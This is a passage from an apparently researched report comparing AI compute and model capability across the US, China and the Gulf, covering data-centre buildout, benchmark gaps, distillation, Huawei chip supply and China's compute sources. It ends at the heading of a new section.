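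Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that on 8 December Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, said it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and network equipment before customers start work. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) adds that Khazna is preparing to hand over the 100-megawatt site in Ajman. Nobody has yet announced that the chips inside the buildings are serving users, and the 2026 deadline will be close.

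Once running, the first phase should provide about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is around three times the compute of Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia, which supports the view that the Gulf can quickly become a serious location, but it is only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, around January 2028. Broadcom delivered that much compute in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026.

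The other 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Officials are likely to spread them across several sites instead of one campus because of the war, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or the timetable. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

Saudi Arabia started later. The kingdom had 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official figures in Hancock's article. To reach its 2030 target, Humain alone would have to build about four times the country's early-2026 capacity. Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*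 (2026). DataVolt's chief executive nonetheless expects the kingdom to become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026) reported.

Humain's other projects are at earlier stages. In October it invited bids for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, with engineering and construction estimated at $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That is $10 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Alexander's range of $10 billion to $20 billion or more, and what it covers helps explain why his figure is so far below Epoch AI's. A 6-gigawatt campus is still at the stage where a contractor advises on the design.

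Humain also plans to install up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia systems. It estimated that these would contain about 27,000 chips and expected to start installing them in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

Qatar's project shows how easily an investment figure can lead to an overestimate of capacity. Alexander says Qai's $20 billion venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield implies several gigawatts of capacity, but by his own cost range it would pay for one or two. At Epoch AI's price, which includes the chips, it would pay for about half a gigawatt.

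Soliman forecasts that the Gulf could receive 5 to 10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade, a larger share than these figures suggest. Alexander cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 44 gigawatts to 156 by 2030. Stargate UAE and Humain's 2030 target together come to 2.9 gigawatts, less than 3% of that growth. The Gulf could reach Soliman's range only if most of the 5-gigawatt campus or Humain's later capacity came online early, or if growth elsewhere slowed. But Soliman puts the European Union below 5%, so even a modest Gulf share could be enough for third place.

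### Whether the Gulf is a centre in its own right

Ranking third in hosted compute is a narrower achievement than being a third centre of AI. The United States and China both train competitive models, employ the researchers who make them, and design the chips. The Gulf does some model training and employs some researchers, but it does very little chip design.

Gulf companies train their own models, but none of these competes at the frontier. G42 has built several language models, and Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that a Saudi government agency began. These models are useful where foreign ones handle Arabic poorly. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" as his company joined the alliance, which an American chip maker had started. The UAE's plan for Stargate is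 to give the whole country access to ChatGPT. The most advanced models are American, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the site will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to them.

The region has done better at attracting people. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce, about twice their share of its population, according to an index that Alexander cites. Boston Consulting Group counted 208,000 international moves by skilled workers and found that 6% were to the UAE, the third-highest share of any country. About three times as many skilled workers moved to Saudi Arabia as left it.

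Most of these workers are migrants who may leave if conditions worsen. Governments are training citizens too, and a Saudi programme to teach AI skills to a million people passed its target within a year. A short course can teach an office worker to use a chatbot, but not to design a frontier model. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the UAE established in Abu Dhabi in 2019 for graduate study, is a more relevant investment, though it is small compared with American and Chinese universities. Soliman warns that data centres without enough skilled staff, software and customers could become "stranded assets", and compares them to China's empty new cities.

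Many of the customers so far are foreign. OpenAI will use Stargate UAE. Fifty of Humain's 84 megawatts of new Nvidia systems are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reported that the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts. Exporting compute is a reasonable business, like exporting oil, but these tenants have sites in other countries and could move new work there when a contract ends.

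The Gulf states depend on the United States most heavily for chips. The supercomputer that G42 agreed in 2026 to install in India will run on chips from the American company Cerebras, although *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) presents the deal as a challenge to American companies. China offers the Gulf little alternative for now. Soliman thinks it cannot yet export enough advanced chips for gigawatt-scale sites, and the UAE has also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips.

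Soliman does not treat this as a flaw, because he wants the Gulf to be a "force multiplier" for American AI. In his view, the two sides would be bound together because the United States lacks power and money and the Gulf lacks chips. On those terms, the Gulf can be a third location for AI without competing with the United States and China. It would still gain jobs, rent and some bargaining power, since a host government can tax a data centre and regulate its use. That bargaining power would shrink if G42, the UAE's leading AI company, sold a majority stake to an American company, because it would then have American owners as well as American chips and tenants.

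## How far Chinese models trail American ones

All three views depend partly on the capability gap, or how far one country's best models trail another's. A wide and lasting gap would support the view that frontier models and compute decide the contest. If the gap is narrow, Chinese companies could manage without the best American models, which would support the view that industrial use decides it.

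Estimates published in 2026 place Chinese models anywhere from almost level with American ones to about eight months behind. Epoch AI, which combines many test scores into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). It was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested.

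China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. It also reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, estimated the gap at about 3%. By December, however, the best American model was 18 points ahead on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

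| Measured by | Date or period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Early October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | 8 December 2026 | 18 points (65 to 47) |

These figures differ in their units, their tests and the models they cover, so most of them can be right at once.

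### What a 40-point lead means

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. If one model leads another by *d* points, it should win this share of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The leading models had ratings of about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points, which gives a win rate of about 56% under the Elo formula. The 2.7% figure means little, because only differences between Elo ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the win rate would still be 56%, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%.

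A 56% win rate shows that people notice little difference between the two models on the questions they usually ask. Both models can answer most of these questions, so many votes may depend on tone and layout. The win rate is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard tasks, such as a day's worth of programming, because few visitors would submit such tasks or be able to check the results.

CAISI uses a similar scale, but its points measure the odds of completing a task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's model should succeed about 88% of the time on an easy task that GPT-5.5 completes 99% of the time, but only about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time. Two models can therefore seem almost equal in ordinary conversation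 but differ greatly on difficult work.

### Turning points into months

Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

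Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. This roughly compares the two countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. From January to late May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. From 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

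An 8-point gap and a four-month lag imply that the frontier was advancing by about two points a month, which is probably too fast. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better, which shortens the lag. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months and the implied pace is 1.3 points a month. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, a rise of about one point a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate.

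### Developers' scores and hidden tests

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores show. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the source of the scores for GLM-5.2, a later model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

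| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | Yes | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |
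| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 79% | 46% | – |

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on that kind of question. Private tests prevent most of this. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its own figures may understate the gap.

Secrecy does not explain everything, though, because the Chinese models are still far behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The science and maths tests, by contrast, are now so easy for leading models that none of them can score far above the others.

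CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for caution about its comparison of American and Chinese models. But it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both only weeks old when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months old, so the lag also varies by field.

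### Kimi K3

The most serious claim that a Chinese model had caught up came on 16 July 2026, when the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the analyst scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 five weeks old, so these results suggested that K3 was only weeks behind.

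Of the 35 tests Moonshot selected, 24 involved images or agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over several steps. The selection left out difficult fields such as cyber skills and very long documents, and included few tests of advanced mathematics.

Some independent results supported Moonshot's claims about its K3 model. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It led a ranking of web-page design and roughly matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

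The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, found a much larger gap in cyber skills in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the program, meaning they could run any code they chose, in an average of 20 cases, while K3 never did.

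The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so six and seven times.

scaling01 used two indexes to estimate K3's lag. On the Artificial Analysis index K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, more than three times as far. At the time, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's method takes account of how hard each test is, so success on easy tests adds little to a strong model's score. The first index is a better guide to everyday usefulness, and Epoch AI's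 is a better guide to work that only the strongest models can do.

### Models that American laboratories hold back

Comparisons of public models leave out models that developers have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though it may have changed before the company launched it for selected partners on 7 April. The first comparable model open to everyone, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Rankings of public models therefore understated the capability of Anthropic's best model for up to three and a half months.

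CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but they probably have less reason to, because they depend more on free downloads to attract users.

Estimates of the gap in months usually count how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese models would take to reach the current frontier. Extending the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index suggested that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The steeper individual trends of Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, almost nine months after the launch. These forecasts are uncertain because they extend a short run of results and rely on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

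### The standing in December 2026

American models had pulled further ahead by the end of the year. On 8 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62, according to Huxiu. Artificial Analysis had ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third when it came out in November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places, and a model needed 51 points to make the list. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, released five days earlier, was twelfth with 47. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol also beat every Chinese model, with 57.

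On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, under which the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 12 points at first and 18 six weeks later. The top American score rose by 7 points in that time and the top Chinese score by 1, so the gap widened because of new models rather than new tests. Comparing these gaps with January's 4 points is misleading, because the new version raised the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers from 45% to 60% and added longer and more realistic tasks.

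The measured gap depends heavily on the test. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Its later figure of 3% followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September. But on the new index's test of independent research, that model scored 13%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On realistic software engineering, it scored 28%, the highest of any open-weight model, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

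Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, which limits what the index can measure. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. He also said they were weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools, which is consistent with the new results.

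A lead of 18 points may not mean a longer lag than before. If American models kept gaining 7 points every six weeks, they would gain 18 points in less than four months. That pace is unlikely to last, since it reflects a burst of releases in November. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the lag at two to three months, but the difficult tests suggest it is longer. Epoch AI's stricter rule and CAISI's two evaluations put it at six to eight months in the first half of the year. K3 may have cut it to about five months in July, and later results do not suggest that it has shrunk further.

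### Cost per task

Chinese models have often made up for lower scores with lower prices. In April DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the CAISI test. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it reasons at length.

By December the price advantage of Chinese models had shrunk or reversed, at least among the stronger models. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 15 points lower. This weakens the view that industrial use matters more to the contest than having the best model. A factory owner needs a good-enough model at a low price, and may now find an American one. However, GLM-5.4 is only one model, and other Chinese models may be much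 cheaper. Companies can also run open-weight models on their own computers, which matters to those that do not want to send data abroad.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The original technique also trains the weaker model to match the probabilities the stronger model gives each possible next word, but companies with closed models rarely reveal these in full. A developer can instead ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. Either way, the developer spends much less on finding out what good answers look like.

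American companies generally forbid customers to use their models in this way. Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories. In July 2026 it said unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly, and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs independent confirmation.

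Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but they cannot show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from it.

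Chinese laboratories have said less. When DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in Nature in 2025, its researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that the web pages in its training data included some text written by other companies' models. Moonshot has not disclosed how it collected the training data for Kimi K3, according to the model's page on Nvidia's website. Chinese commentators can be more direct. Huxiu's analysis describes distillation and Nvidia chips as the two things China's AI developers have relied on for two years.

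In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking distillation more aggressively. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these measures were delaying Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But new American limits on the use of data centres abroad took effect in the same period, so the two causes are hard to separate. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

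### Whether a follower can overtake

Around August to October 2025, Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. In July 2026, scaling01 extended those trends and projected that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027. On Epoch AI's index, the trends never crossed. The American gains in November do not rule out a later change of leader, but they show that a few months of faster progress is weak evidence for one.

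Distillation is only one possible reason for that faster progress. A follower can also see which methods have worked, avoid failed experiments, and concentrate on popular public tests. All these advantages shrink as the follower gets closer. A model trained on another's answers mostly learns what the other can already do, and it cannot learn from an unreleased model. A laboratory can add its own training and move ahead in some tasks, as Moonshot did in web-page design, but copying does little to help it pass the leader overall.

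Copying a leading model's answers, known as distillation, may also leave gaps where those answers are unavailable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyber attacks. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for attack code, which leaves fewer examples to copy. But K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, and companies have no such reason to block answers to math problems.

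*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important issue is what would happen to the gap if American laboratories slowed down. It separates the abilities China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other means. If most of China's progress is derived, an American slowdown would slow Chinese laboratories too, and blocking distillation would widen the gap. If most of it is homegrown, Chinese laboratories would keep advancing and could overtake American ones, but they would have to find new methods themselves, which takes a large number of experiments and the chips to run them.

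## Whether China can close the gap in computing power

Most of the AI chips China makes for itself are Huawei's Ascends, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures many of them. In its 2026 study of Huawei's plans to 2031, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, a ratio of roughly 25 to one.

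### What holds back Chinese chips

A chip's speed depends heavily on how many transistors, or tiny switches, the manufacturer can fit on it. The best mass-production process at China's SMIC fits about 113 million per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore prints each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

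SMIC also throws away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the share of chips that work, below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large chips suffer most. If defects fall at random with density *D*, a piece of silicon with area *A* escapes them all with probability

e^(−*DA*)

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a production line on which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work would have only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips work. This is probably why Huawei built its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, whereas the earlier 910C had two of about 665. At the defect rate in the example, 35% of the smaller pieces would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones. The change also made the chip slower. The 950 has about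 half the peak speed of an H100, while Epoch AI rates the 910C at about three-quarters.

Even so, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder for China to get than processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of them. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia's HBM, while China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity.

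Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, half use memory slower than HBM, 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. In September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

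Software wastes some of the speed of Huawei's chips. Most programs for running large models were developed around CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. Software can make a large difference to speed. On one rack of Nvidia chips, changing only the serving software raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek once tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Software is still the limit that China can most easily remove, because better code requires no imported machinery.

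### What electricity can make up for

Carnegie's analysis found that China already has enough power for every chip it can plausibly make. This casts doubt on the suggestion in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) that the country's vast construction of power plants could help narrow the AI gap. Huawei's chips need little power, and 16,000 of them would draw about 23 megawatts, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need a little over 2 gigawatts, less than half of what the UAE plans for a single campus.

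As in the Gulf, cheap power saves little compared with the capital cost of a data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power, almost as much per gigawatt as a typical American one. Its servers would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year at full load, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour would save about $15 million a year, or 0.2% of the capital cost.

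The extra power Huawei's chips need depends on the chip and the task. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 when running a trained model. The older 910C uses about three times as much. Plentiful electricity is therefore most useful for running China's older chips.

### The memory calculation

Epoch AI's study estimates how much compute Huawei could produce with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It multiplies the ratio of Nvidia's usable memory to Huawei's by the ratio of Nvidia's compute per gigabyte to Huawei's.

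| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The first row reflects CXMT's expansion. SemiAnalysis expects the company to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. That would cut Nvidia's memory lead by a factor of almost seven. Over the same two years, Nvidia will move to chips that do far more computation per gigabyte of memory, so its lead in total compute only halves.

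The 200-to-one gap is much wider than the 25-to-one gap at the start of this section because the larger figure leaves out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. As the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend more on CXMT.

Smuggling could not close the gap. If Huawei obtained ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from smugglers as from Chinese factories in 2028, its total supply would be 11 times as large and would match Nvidia's. But Nvidia would still get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That output would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, up from just under 1 million without smuggling. Epoch AI calls smuggling on this scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion.

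The ninefold lead is the least certain number in the calculation, because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its 2028 chips will have. Huawei's plans are also changing, and it presented a faster schedule in September, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). If Huawei doubled the speed of its 2028 chip without adding memory, the gap would fall from about 100 times to 50, provided SMIC could supply the extra silicon.

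Huawei is also less far behind in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, than in peak speed. Bandwidth may matter more than arithmetic speed when a model is answering users, because the chip often has to wait for data from memory. The 2028 gap in bandwidth is 32-fold.

Epoch AI considered a deliberately generous scenario for 2030 in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. China's official target for its total AI computing capacity, reported by Hart (2026) in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, is no higher. If the target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia is making this year.

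### Where China's compute comes from

Huawei's output is only part of the computing power Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in early 2026, counts four sources.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
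| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports are the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. The largest group is about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this understates their usefulness, because the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth and runs models well.

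Company reports also show roughly how many domestic chips exist. Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the computing power of these chips, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others account for the rest. It remains uncertain how much of their promised speed the chips deliver.

Epoch AI's higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, falls well inside ChinaTalk's range. The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newer, faster chips in 2025. More importantly, nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling.

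Rented capacity is the largest source and the least certain. ChinaTalk's analyst had to guess the size of clusters in Southeast Asia and add a multiplier for unreported ones. All four major American cloud companies declined to say how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's compute, which is close to ChinaTalk's proportion. A South China Morning Post report, relayed by the Russian site ServerNews, forecasts that rented capacity will grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, though the American limits of November 2026 may prevent that.

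ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. All four are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the range is probably too wide, unless the analyst has missed a source.

A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on demand, also put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It estimated that Chinese users and laboratories need at least 558,000, then divided by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips in use at any moment. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% is close to a guess. Assuming 10% would give a total of 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

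One forecast of the compute China would add to these totals in 2026 gave a median equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 375,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It expected licensed Nvidia H200s to supply about 60% and Huawei about 25%. Beijing then blocked the H200s at customs, and in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had earned nothing from selling them in China, according to AI Central.

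Beijing could quickly increase China's computing power by allowing in more of Nvidia's H200 chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would alone raise ChinaTalk's count of compute inside China by about a third. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Over the next two years, decisions in Washington and Beijing about chip imports could therefore affect China's computing power more than anything Huawei does.

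### Horinger and DeepSeek's live traffic

In November 2026, Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

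The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The gap between their largest sites is wider, with Colossus 2 having 14 times Horinger's compute. The size of a single site matters mainly for the biggest training runs, and China is likely to fall further behind on this measure. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while the compute of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months.

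On 1 December, however, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. It said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, requests averaged 98,000 tokens each. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

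Caching explains some of that speed. A cache stores the model's work on text it has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the cache covered 97.2% of the input, so the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Caching is a legitimate way to speed up a service, and American companies use it too, but it makes the 277 milliseconds a poor measure of the chip's performance.

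DeepSeek's statement is believable because serving its paying customers does not take many chips. In a leaked meeting with investors in July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that this many chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with a Flash model, and that DeepSeek's paying customers need 3 to 10 trillion.

Both reports can be true because serving users and training a frontier model place different demands on chips. Chips that serve users can work in fairly small groups, and their arithmetic speed matters less. In training, every chip must keep exchanging updates with the others. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs when serving users and eight to ten in training.

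### The optimists' case

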